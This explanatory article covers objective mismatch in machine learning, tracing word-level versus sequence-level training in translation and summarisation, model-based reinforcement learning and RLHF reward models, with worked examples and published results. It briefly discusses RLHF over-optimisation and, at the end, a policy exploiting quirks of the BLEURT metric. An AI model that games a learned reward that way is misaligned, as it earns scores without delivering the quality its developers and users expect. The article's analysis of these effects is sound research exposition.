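# What "objective mismatch" means in machine learning: sequence training, model-based reinforcement learning and RLHF

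## The general idea and the terms needed to follow it

In machine learning, objective mismatch occurs when developers train a system on one objective and judge it by a second metric, hoping that the metric will improve too even though the two are often uncorrelated. This general definition follows *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which studied the control of simulated machines. The idea is older than the name, and researchers have used the phrase or its near-synonym "loss-evaluation mismatch" in three settings.

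In text generation, developers train a model to predict one word at a time but score the finished text as a whole, for instance with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, called this "Loss-Evaluation Mismatch". In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict how a machine responds to commands and uses those predictions to plan. The mismatch here is between accurate prediction and success at the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants, a network learns to imitate people's choices between answers, and a language model then learns to score well with that network. Mismatches can therefore arise at several points between the people's choices and the tests applied to the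 finished assistant. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, extended the term "objective mismatch" to RLHF.

### Losses and likelihood

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the loss. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. It therefore needs a loss with a usable slope, which in practice means a differentiable one.

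Many quantities that people care about have no such slope. The standard example is a classifier's error rate, which is the average of the "0/1 loss" that counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. A very small change to a parameter usually changes no predictions, so the error rate stays the same and its slope is zero. When a prediction does flip, the error rate jumps. BLEU has the same problem because it depends on which words the model picks. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

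The most common substitute comes from likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data. A language model builds up the probability of a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, given an input $x$, one word at a time:

$$p_\theta(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. (Current models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the formula is the same.) Maximising this product is equivalent to minimising its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss:

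$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

Suppose a model gives the three words of a reference sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The likelihood is 0.09 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 2.41. A model certain of every correct word would have a loss of zero. Each word's term in the loss is calculated given the correct preceding words and depends only on the probability of the correct next word, so how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong words doesn't affect the loss.

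### Policies, rewards and learned models

Reinforcement learning starts from a different kind of signal. An agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

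$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody tells the thermostat which action was right. It has to find out by trial and error.

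Trial and error is slow, and on real machines it is expensive. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the number of real trials needed by learning a dynamics model, $p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the thermostat, it would predict how fast the room warms with the heater on. Developers usually fit the model by likelihood, as they do a language model. They record transitions on the real system and adjust $\theta$ until the model gives those transitions high probability. A controller then uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. In this standard scheme, developers do not use the reward to fit the model.

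RLHF has a different difficulty, because nobody can write down a reward function for a good answer to an arbitrary question. The policy here is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and the whole answer counts as a single action. The reward comes from a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one score $r$. Its training data are comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of preference, is that the probability of the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

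$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})}$$

Taking the negative logarithm, as before, gives the pairwise loss:

$$L = \log\left(1 + \exp(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Lambert and Calandra print the two scores in the reverse order, which, taken literally, would train the model to prefer rejected answers. Lambert's textbook uses the order given here.

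Adding ten points to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score. Developers commonly report a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the rater's choice higher. Because accuracy only counts right and wrong answers, it has no usable slope for training, and the pairwise loss is itself a surrogate for it. Developers then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, normally with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the language model it started as. This penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

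### When a substitute does no harm

Models are commonly trained on a substitute for the target loss, called a surrogate, and for some problems this is provably safe. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) defines the relevant property, consistency: any sequence of classifiers that drives the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the expected target loss to its minimum. For ordinary classification, *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) summarises the classical result that a simple pointwise condition called calibration guarantees consistency with the 0/1 loss for a broad family of convex surrogates. Numerical bounds also relate a classifier's distance from the best surrogate loss to its distance from the best error rate.

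The guarantee assumes, though, that training can search over essentially all functions, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. It also depends on the target loss: the same paper shows that the argument does not hold in general for the adversarial loss, which counts a classifier as wrong if some small change to the input would make it err. Even for plain classification with $n$ classes, a consistent surrogate needs predictions of at least $n-1$ dimensions, according to *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (2024). This is a reason to study surrogates that use fewer dimensions but give up part of the guarantee.

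Consistency describes what happens as the surrogate approaches its minimum. It does not guarantee that the better of two imperfect systems has the better surrogate value. For example, suppose the surrogate is cross-entropy. Model A gives the correct next word a probability of 0.40 and no other word more than 0.05. Model B gives the correct word 0.45 and a single wrong word 0.55. B has the lower loss, 0.80 against 0.92, but if each model outputs its most probable word, only A is correct.

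Such cases can cancel out over a large body of text, and they must often do so, since even Wiseman and Rush, who set out to improve on word-level training, call it very effective. A substitute becomes a mismatch when the cases don't cancel out and better values of the substitute no longer indicate better systems. This can easily happen with dynamics models. Lambert and colleagues point out that a model can serve a task well without being accurate everywhere, while a model that is accurate overall may be too inaccurate in the few places where the task needs precision. A likelihood averaged over all the data cannot distinguish between these two cases.

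Objective mismatch differs from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so the same metric looks good on the training data and bad on fresh data. In a mismatch, the trained quantity may improve on fresh data as well. Lambert makes this distinction for RLHF, where the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, but the score was never quite the right measure. Adding more data of the same kind, a natural remedy for overfitting, may do nothing for a mismatch.

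### Three claims under one word

Writers who report a mismatch may be claiming any of three things, and the evidence needed differs.

The weakest claim is that, across a collection of models, those with better values of the trained quantity do not reliably have better values of the wanted one. Researchers test this correlation by scoring many models on both and looking for a trend. The result depends heavily on which models are included, so a correlation coefficient means little without that information. If the collection includes barely trained models, almost any two measures of quality will appear to agree, because training has improved both. Among finished models with nearly equal losses, the agreement can vanish.

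A claim about timing concerns a single training run, in which the two quantities reach their best values at different points. Stuhr and Brauer (2020), in *Don't miss the mismatch*, give a clear example from outside the three settings above. They studied networks that first learn a "pretext" task requiring no human labels, such as reconstructing an image, and whose internal features are then used for a target task such as classification. They took the features of a network that reconstructed small photographs at successive stages of its training and fitted a new classifier to each set. The classifiers' loss began to rise from around the 40th pass through the data, although both models still converged properly. They measure the damage as the target loss at a given step minus the lowest target loss reached up to then. This difference stays at zero as long as further pretext training does no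 harm.

The strongest claim is that pushing one quantity up pushes the other down. A gap in timing does not establish this causal claim, since a noisy score can peak early by chance and other things change during a run besides the quantity under study. The drop has to exceed the noise, and ideally it should grow or shrink with the pressure applied. Stuhr and Brauer report performance losses of roughly 0.1 to 5 per cent in many of their set-ups on three image datasets, and of up to 25 to 59 per cent in extreme cases on a fourth. The smallest of these losses would be weak evidence of harm, but the largest are hard to dismiss. In RLHF, the corresponding claim, called over-optimisation, is that as the policy trains against a learned score, the quality that the score stood for first rises and then falls.

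One of the three claims can be true when another is false. The two quantities can correlate weakly across finished models even if training improved every model. They can also correlate strongly across a varied collection of models even if every training run eventually does harm when continued for long enough. The claims also have different practical implications. If weak correlation is the only problem, developers can train as before and use the wanted measure to choose among the resulting models. If the problem is a gap in timing, they need to stop training earlier. If optimisation itself does the harm, stopping early limits the damage, but further improvement requires a different objective.

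### Four questions to ask

Whenever the term appears, a reader can ask what training optimises, what people want from the result, whether anyone can measure this during training, and which component is learned from data.

Word-by-word training and dynamics-model training both optimise a likelihood. RLHF has two objectives, because the reward model minimises the pairwise loss and the policy then maximises the reward model's score. A claim that "the objective" was mismatched in RLHF is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which one.

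The goal of a system is often less settled than it looks. In a simulated control task, the designer has written the reward, and success means collecting it. BLEU, by contrast, is a proxy for a reader's opinion of a translation, so a system can remove the mismatch between cross-entropy and BLEU and still disappoint readers. For a chat assistant, the goal might be a benchmark score, a human judge's rating or user satisfaction, and these may not match.

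What developers can do about a mismatch depends on whether they can measure the quantity they want during training. They can compute BLEU on held-out sentences at any time, and can even train models to improve it. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) reports better text from models trained directly for the test-time score. In a control task, developers can measure the reward by running the controller, which takes time but gives a definite number. They can only estimate the satisfaction of future users, using samples and proxies.

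The three settings differ in which component is learned. In text generation, it is the text generator being evaluated, and the metric is a fixed formula. In model-based reinforcement learning, it is the model of the environment, and the reward is usually given. In RLHF, the reward itself is learned from a limited set of comparisons by raters who may not resemble the eventual users. The policy then trains against this reward model, including any errors it contains, so training treats an answer that scores high by mistake as a good answer.

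## Word-by-word training, whole-sentence scores and human judges, 2015 to 2020

In 2015, developers usually trained neural translators and summarisers, by cross-entropy, to predict each word of a human-written text from the correct words before it. Developers still use this next-word loss in the first stage of training language models. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and three colleagues at Facebook criticised it on two grounds in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

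One problem was that the model is never trained on its own output. In training it always continues a correct text, but when it generates, it continues whatever it has written so far. After one wrong word, that text is unlike those it trained on, and further mistakes become more likely. Ranzato and colleagues named this exposure bias.

Their other complaint was that models were trained on a word-level loss but evaluated with a score for the whole text, here BLEU for translations and image captions and ROUGE for summaries. They didn't name this mismatch, but a year later Wiseman and Rush, who credited both complaints to Ranzato's team, called it "loss-evaluation mismatch". By 2017 other researchers used the label as a defined term. *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score* (Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov, 2017) applies it to any discrepancy between the metric that training optimises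 and the target metric.

BLEU compares runs of one to four consecutive words, called n-grams. For one translation and one reference, Zhukov and colleagues write it as

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A translation cannot gain by repeating a matching phrase, because each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. $BP$ is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the translation is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, for a reference of $r$ words and a translation of $c$ words. A translation of eight words against a reference of ten therefore keeps 78 per cent of its score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. ROUGE-2, the version that Ranzato's team used, is the share of the reference's two-word runs that appear in the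 summary.

### A three-word example

Suppose the correct output is a three-word sentence. Model A gives each correct word a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over many other words. Model B gives the first two correct words higher probabilities than Model A does, but it gives a wrong third word a higher probability than the correct one.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Likelihood | Loss | Output |
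|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 1.53 | correct |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 (wrong word: 0.5) | 0.324 | 1.13 | last word wrong |

The last column assumes greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its most probable word at each step. B has the higher likelihood because the high probabilities it assigns to the two easy words more than make up for the third, but only A produces the right sentence. A more thorough search would not correct B's output, since B's most probable complete sentence, at 0.405, is the wrong one. Exposure bias does not explain the error either, because B goes wrong right after two correct words, the same situation it was trained in.

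### Curing one complaint without the other

The complaints are separate, so a method can address one without addressing the other. Ranzato and colleagues compared two such methods with plain cross-entropy and with their own method, MIXER.

Data as Demonstrator (DAD), also called scheduled sampling, addresses exposure bias. It sometimes replaces the correct previous word with the model's own prediction, and does so more often as training proceeds. However, the target is still the next word of the reference, regardless of what the model has just produced. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", DAD trains it to add "walk" a second time.

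End-to-end backpropagation (E2E), a baseline the team devised, feeds the model a weighted mixture of its top few predictions instead of a single word. The mixture varies smoothly, so gradients can flow back through it. The model again learns from its own predictions, but the loss is still word-by-word cross-entropy. Only MIXER also scores the whole text. The table lists these properties with the test scores under greedy decoding.

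| Method | Avoids exposure bias | Loss on whole text | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | no | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| DAD | yes | no | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| E2E | yes | no | 12.78 | 17.77 | 26.42 |
| MIXER | yes | yes | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

On German–English translation, DAD alone achieves 2.4 of MIXER's 3.0 points of improvement, so most of the benefit could come from training on the model's own output. On summaries, DAD scores below plain cross-entropy, and only MIXER, which uses a new loss, improves. Length may explain some of the difference, because the summaries were headlines of about ten words, which leave less room for errors to build up than translated sentences averaging 17.5 words. A method designed to remove exposure bias can also produce worse text. E2E, which targets the same problem as DAD,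 gains almost nothing on translation and scores below cross-entropy on the other two tasks.

### The earlier remedy in statistical translation

Translation researchers had dealt with the gap between loss and metric before neural networks arrived. Statistical translation systems ranked candidate translations with a log-linear model, a weighted combination of several scores. In 2003 Franz Och introduced minimum error rate training, which chooses the weights to optimize the evaluation metric directly. The method became standard practice and was used in Moses, the statistical system that served as a baseline in several early neural papers.

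Neural translation systems at first omitted this step. Earlier methods for optimising a test metric worked only for linear models or needed a great many samples, according to Ranzato and colleagues, and a neural network has far too many parameters for either approach. The remedies of 2015 and 2016 were attempts to restore the step.

### MIXER: rewarding whole texts

MIXER treats the text generator as a policy. The model writes a complete text $\hat y$, receives its BLEU or ROUGE score as a reward $r(\hat y)$, and trains to maximise the expected reward. Written as a loss, this is

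$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(\hat y)\right]$$

The expectation covers every text the model might write, which is far too many to list, so the method estimates it from a single sampled text. It uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each word $v$ in the vocabulary, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that word at step $t$ is

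$$\left(r(\hat y) - \bar r_t\right)\left(p_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = \hat y_t]\right)$$

where $\bar r_t$ is an estimate of the average reward and the last term is 1 for the word that the model chose and 0 for all others. If the text scored better than average, a training step makes the chosen words more likely. If it scored worse, the step makes them less likely. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it needs no slope, and any metric will do.

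An untrained model choosing from around 10,000 words almost never writes a sentence of 10 to 30 words that overlaps with the reference, so REINFORCE has little to reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start in any reasonable time. MIXER therefore begins with ordinary cross-entropy training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, keeping cross-entropy for the rest, and extends the REINFORCE part backwards in stages until it covers the whole sentence.

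The gains depended on the metric used as the reward. Training the summariser on ROUGE raised its ROUGE score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered its BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80, an early case in which raising one measure of text quality lowered another. Training on BLEU instead raised BLEU to 9.32 and gave a ROUGE score of 15.1. BLEU probably fell under ROUGE training because ROUGE-2 measures only how much of the reference a summary recovers and ignores superfluous words, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output matches the reference.

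### Minimum risk training: comparing candidates

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, started from the same expected score but estimated it from many candidates at once. They define a loss $\Delta(y, y^*)$ between a candidate translation $y$ and the reference $y^*$, normally the negative of a sentence-level BLEU score. The risk for a source sentence $x$ is the average of this loss over a sampled set of candidates $S(x)$:

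$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S(x)} Q(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

The weights $Q$ are the model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one over the sample. A small $\alpha$ makes them more even. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.005 worked well on the validation data, but 0.1 sharply reduced BLEU.

Their example has three candidates with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, the first being the best. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 puts the most probability on the worst candidate and has a risk of −0.50, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give a risk of −0.83. Minimising the risk therefore moves probability towards better candidates. It also distinguishes a nearly right translation from a hopeless one, whereas cross-entropy treats both only as not being the reference.

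Adding risk training after ordinary training, with about 100 samples per sentence, raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets. The gains were much smaller for English–French (29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the Chinese–English data had four reference translations for each sentence instead of one, and because Chinese is less closely related to English than French and German are.

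Training directly on a metric still left a small mismatch, because the training loss scored individual sentences while the reported metrics pool a whole test set. When the team used translation edit rate (TER), an error measure on which lower is better, as the training loss, the resulting TER was 53.83, slightly worse than the 53.48 from training on BLEU. It also worsened NIST, another overlap metric, from 8.26 under likelihood training to 6.02.

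In their training curves, BLEU on the validation set peaked after about 20 hours of ordinary likelihood training and then fell steeply. This matches the timing claim from the previous section, but the BLEU curve alone cannot rule out ordinary overfitting.

### What an expected score leaves out

MIXER and minimum risk training both average scores over texts that the model might produce, but a user sees only the text that the decoder returns. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) define the real aim as maximising the reward of the model's top-scoring candidate, and treat the expected reward as an approximation to it.

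The three-word example shows that the approximation can fail. Let the reward be 1 for exactly the right sentence and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then the likelihood of the right sentence, which is 0.216 for A and 0.324 for B. B scores better on expected reward, as it does on cross-entropy, even though greedy decoding gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Enough further training on either objective would push B towards the right third word, but until then neither objective reliably shows which model's output is better.

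Shu and colleagues also measured how well a likelihood-trained translation model ranks its own best candidates. For each source sentence, they compared the model's scores for the four best candidates with two quality metrics, one of them BLEU, and found an extremely low correlation. Likelihood training had steered the model towards good translations in general, but the model's scores were a poor guide to which of the top few was best.

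### Beam-search optimisation: training the ranking

Wiseman and Rush built the search into training. Beam search keeps the $K$ highest-scoring partial sentences at each step, extends each of them by every possible next word and again keeps the best $K$. It often finds better complete sentences than greedy decoding, at several times the cost. Their method gives partial sentences a score $f$ instead of a probability and penalises the model whenever the correct beginning is in danger of dropping off the list:

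$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\left[1 - f(y_{1:t}) + f(\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the correct beginning and $\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t}$ is the candidate in $K$th place. The penalty $\Delta_t$ is zero when the correct beginning leads that candidate by at least one point, and positive otherwise. The rule is stricter at the last word, where the correct sentence must lead every wrong one. When the correct beginning falls behind, the search restarts from it, so the model also learns from the later part of the sentence.

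With log-probabilities as the scores, this loss ranks the two models in the example correctly. A has zero loss because its correct sentence scores well above every alternative. B has a loss at the last word because it gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.324 and the wrong one 0.405.

The method also addresses label bias, a problem that Wiseman and Rush added to the original two. An ordinary generator's probabilities must sum to one at every step, so the continuations of a wrong beginning share as much total probability as those of a right one. Unnormalised scores avoid this because the model can give low scores to every continuation of a bad beginning.

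Like MIXER, beam-search optimisation failed from a random start and needed cross-entropy training first. It was also slower, processing 1,458 words and punctuation marks a second with a training beam of six, against 13,038 for the ordinary method. On the German–English data that Ranzato's team had used, it raised BLEU from 24.03 to 26.36 with a test beam of five. For putting shuffled words back in order, the score rose from 29.8 to 33.2. For grammatical parsing, the share of words attached correctly rose from 88.5 to 91.0 per cent with a beam of five but fell slightly under greedy decoding, from 87.3 to 86.9. That fits the idea that the model had learned to work with the search used at test time.

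Most of the translation gain did not come from using BLEU in the loss, although the method was presented as a fix for loss-evaluation mismatch. In the main experiment, $\Delta_t$ was larger for mistakes that lowered BLEU more. When Wiseman and Rush instead set $\Delta_t$ to 1 for every mistake, BLEU on the development data fell only from 28.45 to 28.21.

### How the remedies compare

The published scores do not show which remedy is best, because the teams started from different models. Wiseman and Rush warn that their results are not directly comparable with MIXER's, since their cross-entropy model alone scored higher than MIXER. Edunov, Ott and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Wiseman and Rush baseline and applied risk training to it in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017).

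| Starting model | Method added | BLEU before | BLEU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and Rush | beam-search optimisation | 24.03 | 26.36 | 2.33 |
| Rebuilt by Edunov and colleagues | risk training | 23.93 | 26.68 | 2.75 |

The 0.42-point advantage is modest. In the team's other experiments, results from five losses that score or compare whole sentences differed by at most a third of a point, so the exact form of the loss seems to matter little.

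The strength of the starting model mattered more. On a better translation network that already scored 32.23, risk training added 0.61 points. Label smoothing, a simple change to the word-level loss, had already added 0.45. It discourages overconfidence by giving every word in the vocabulary a small share of the target probability, and it requires no sampling or BLEU scores. On a much larger English–French task, risk training added 0.37 points to one strong model and 0.20 to an even stronger one.

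Edunov and colleagues also found that a weighted mixture of risk and word-level loss scored higher (32.85) than risk training alone (32.45). In their headline experiments, training on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, raised ROUGE-1 from 36.53 to 36.96 but lowered ROUGE-2 from 18.10 to 17.61. Ranzato's team had seen the same trade-off between metrics. None of these comparisons included human ratings.

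To avoid sampling, Zhukov and colleagues derived a differentiable lower bound on expected BLEU, under the simplifying assumption that no word occurs twice in the reference, and used it for the final stage of training. On the small German–English dataset, greedy BLEU rose from 26.60 to 27.83, compared with 27.16 for REINFORCE. With a beam of five, the advantage over cross-entropy shrank to about half a point. On a larger dataset, the bound raised greedy BLEU from 17.12 to 18.65 but gave no gain with beam search, scoring 19.03 against 19.23 for cross-entropy.

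### How much does exposure bias matter?

Every remedy here except the lower bound was also meant to address exposure bias, so a rise in BLEU could come from reducing either problem or both. Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters, and the early results are mixed.

The best evidence that exposure bias matters comes from translation with beam search. Wiseman and Rush report BLEU scores of 20.28 for cross-entropy, 21.83 for MIXER and 22.40 for DAD, using the original German–English systems with a beam of ten. DAD never uses BLEU in training, yet it beat MIXER, which optimises BLEU directly. BLEU-based costs also had only a small effect in beam-search optimisation. In both cases, practice on the model's own output seems to have helped more than the choice of metric. But beam-search optimisation also removed label bias and taught the model to rank whole sentences, so its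 gain cannot all be attributed to reducing exposure bias.

DAD's poor result on summaries and E2E's failure on all three tasks suggest that exposure bias is not the main obstacle. If it were, removing it should have helped more consistently. But DAD also has the repeated "walk" flaw, so its poor results might reflect bad targets rather than show that exposure bias is unimportant.

Edunov and colleagues normally generated new candidates throughout training, so that the model always learned from its current mistakes. Generating all the candidates once, before training, was 26 times faster but reduced BLEU from 32.85 to 32.44. That was only about a quarter of a point above the word-level model's 32.21, so most of the benefit of the sentence-level score depended on generating new candidates during training.

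### Higher BLEU, the same human ratings

All these comparisons use BLEU to measure success, but people who use a translator care about how good the translation is. In 2016, Google's engineers tested whether the gains in BLEU made translations any better for readers.

They first trained their neural English–French system on 36 million sentence pairs by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving. They then trained it to maximize expected reward plus likelihood, with likelihood given a weight of 0.017. Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the smaller of two values, the share of the output's n-grams found in the reference and the share of the reference's n-grams found in the output. The first stage took six days and the second about three.

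For single models, the extra stage raised English–French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. The English–German score fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development data. The engineers then combined eight English–French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English–French system | BLEU | Average human rating |
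|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reward training added | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | not given | 4.82 |

BLEU went up by 0.81 while the ratings stayed flat. The engineers offered three explanations: 500 sentences might be too few, the gain might be too small for people to notice, or BLEU might not match translation quality as raters perceive it.

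The phrase-based system gives a rough way to weigh these explanations. The neural system beat it by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At the same rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would have raised ratings by about 0.14 points. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of one point, the average over 500 sentences has a standard error of about 0.045, small enough to detect a gain of 0.14. On that assumption, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the extra BLEU points raised ratings less than the earlier ones had. But the assumption could be wrong, and ratings may not rise at a constant rate with BLEU.

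Some of the gain came from correcting faults that a better decoder could also correct without retraining. With plain beam search, reward training raised development BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. Google's decoder adjusted for sentence length and penalised translations that skipped part of the source. With those adjustments tuned, the likelihood-trained model reached 31.4 and the reward-trained model 32.2, so the gain from reward training fell by about half, from 1.7 points to 0.8.

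The results made the engineers doubt whether the step improved translation or only BLEU, and they left it out of the models they trained on Google's production data.

Shen and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. Two evaluators compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced each one. Each preferred the risk-trained version for a little over half the sentences and the likelihood-trained version for about a quarter, and judged the rest equal. The sample is small, but a margin of more than two to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

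The two results are consistent when we consider the size of the gains. Risk training had added 5 to 7 BLEU points to a fairly weak Chinese–English model, and readers noticed, whereas reward training added less than one point to Google's much stronger system, and readers saw no improvement. BLEU can distinguish a poor system from a decent one without being able to rank two good ones. Shu and colleagues cite a 2019 translation competition in which almost every automatic metric's correlation with human judgement dropped to zero or below when only the few best systems were compared. The mismatch between BLEU and readers' judgements therefore became more serious as translation systems improved.

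Summarisation had the same problem. In 2017 Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to score well on ROUGE, and found that a higher score did not guarantee a more readable summary.

### Does the reward do the work?

Later research questioned whether even the BLEU gains came from the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) summarise a 2019 study led by Leshem Choshen. The study found that REINFORCE and minimum risk training, as used in machine translation, mostly promoted words that were already fairly probable under the likelihood-trained model. It also suggested that some of the improvement came from a change in the shape of the probability distribution, regardless of which texts earned a high reward.

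A large vocabulary is an obstacle if the method can learn about a word only by trying it. Yehudai and colleagues tested this by cutting the output language's vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 word pieces to 1,000. Reinforcement learning then added 0.8 to 1.6 BLEU points on four language pairs, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 with the full vocabulary. It also promoted correct words from much lower in the model's ranking. But the smaller vocabulary made the starting models so much worse that they still scored lower after reinforcement learning. For German–English, the final scores were 23.23 with the small vocabulary and 25.67 with the large one.

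The team therefore kept the full vocabulary and changed the final layer of the network, which converts its internal state into a score for each word. They took this layer's parameters from an existing language model, where words with similar uses have similar parameters, and held them fixed. The translator could then apply what it learned about one word to related words. This made reinforcement learning more effective, by 1.5 BLEU points on average, and human evaluation also showed an improvement. The earlier gains were thus small partly because the training method barely explored. This is a separate problem from having the wrong metric, since even a perfect metric would not have helped much with words that the model never tried.

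### Rewards that imitate human judges

If BLEU no longer reflects what readers want, developers can look for a better reward. Shu and colleagues compared sentence-level BLEU as a reward with BLEURT, a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict the scores people give to translations, on four language pairs.

Their loss takes ten candidates from beam search, finds the ones with the highest and lowest reward, and requires the model to score the better one higher by a margin:

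$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - s_\theta(y_{\text{best}}) + s_\theta(y_{\text{worst}})\right)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the model's score for a translation and the margin $m$ grows with the difference in reward. Because only two candidates enter the loss, it needs much less memory than risk training, an advantage when the reward is itself a large network.

| Translation into English from | BLEU: before | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: before | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
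|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

BLEURT rose in all four cases, while BLEU fell in three, including by 8 points for Japanese. At least one metric was therefore a poor measure of how the quality of the Japanese translations had changed, and only human judges could determine which.

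For German, Russian and Japanese, the team asked three workers on an online platform to compare each pair of translations for adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training tends to improve adequacy and coverage.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained model beat the original on adequacy in 24 per cent of comparisons and lost in 22 per cent. On coverage it won 23 per cent and lost 17 per cent. There were at most 150 comparisons, so these margins amount to about three sentences for adequacy and nine for coverage, both well within the range of chance. For Japanese, where the metrics disagreed most, the BLEURT-trained model lost more often than it won on adequacy. The BLEU-trained model beat the original on adequacy by a wider margin, 26 to 16 per cent.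 When raters compared the two trained models directly, the BLEURT-trained one was slightly ahead on adequacy and coverage and level on fluency.

The experiment shows that an 8-point fall in BLEU does not necessarily make translations much worse for readers, since the raters' verdict on the Japanese translations was mixed. The researchers examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 to be better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse. However, they did the judging themselves and had selected cases where the metrics disagreed strongly. They also noticed that BLEURT could be erratic with rare words. Changing only a basketball player's surname in a translation changed the score substantially. A policy trained for long enough against such a metric might learn to exploit these quirks.

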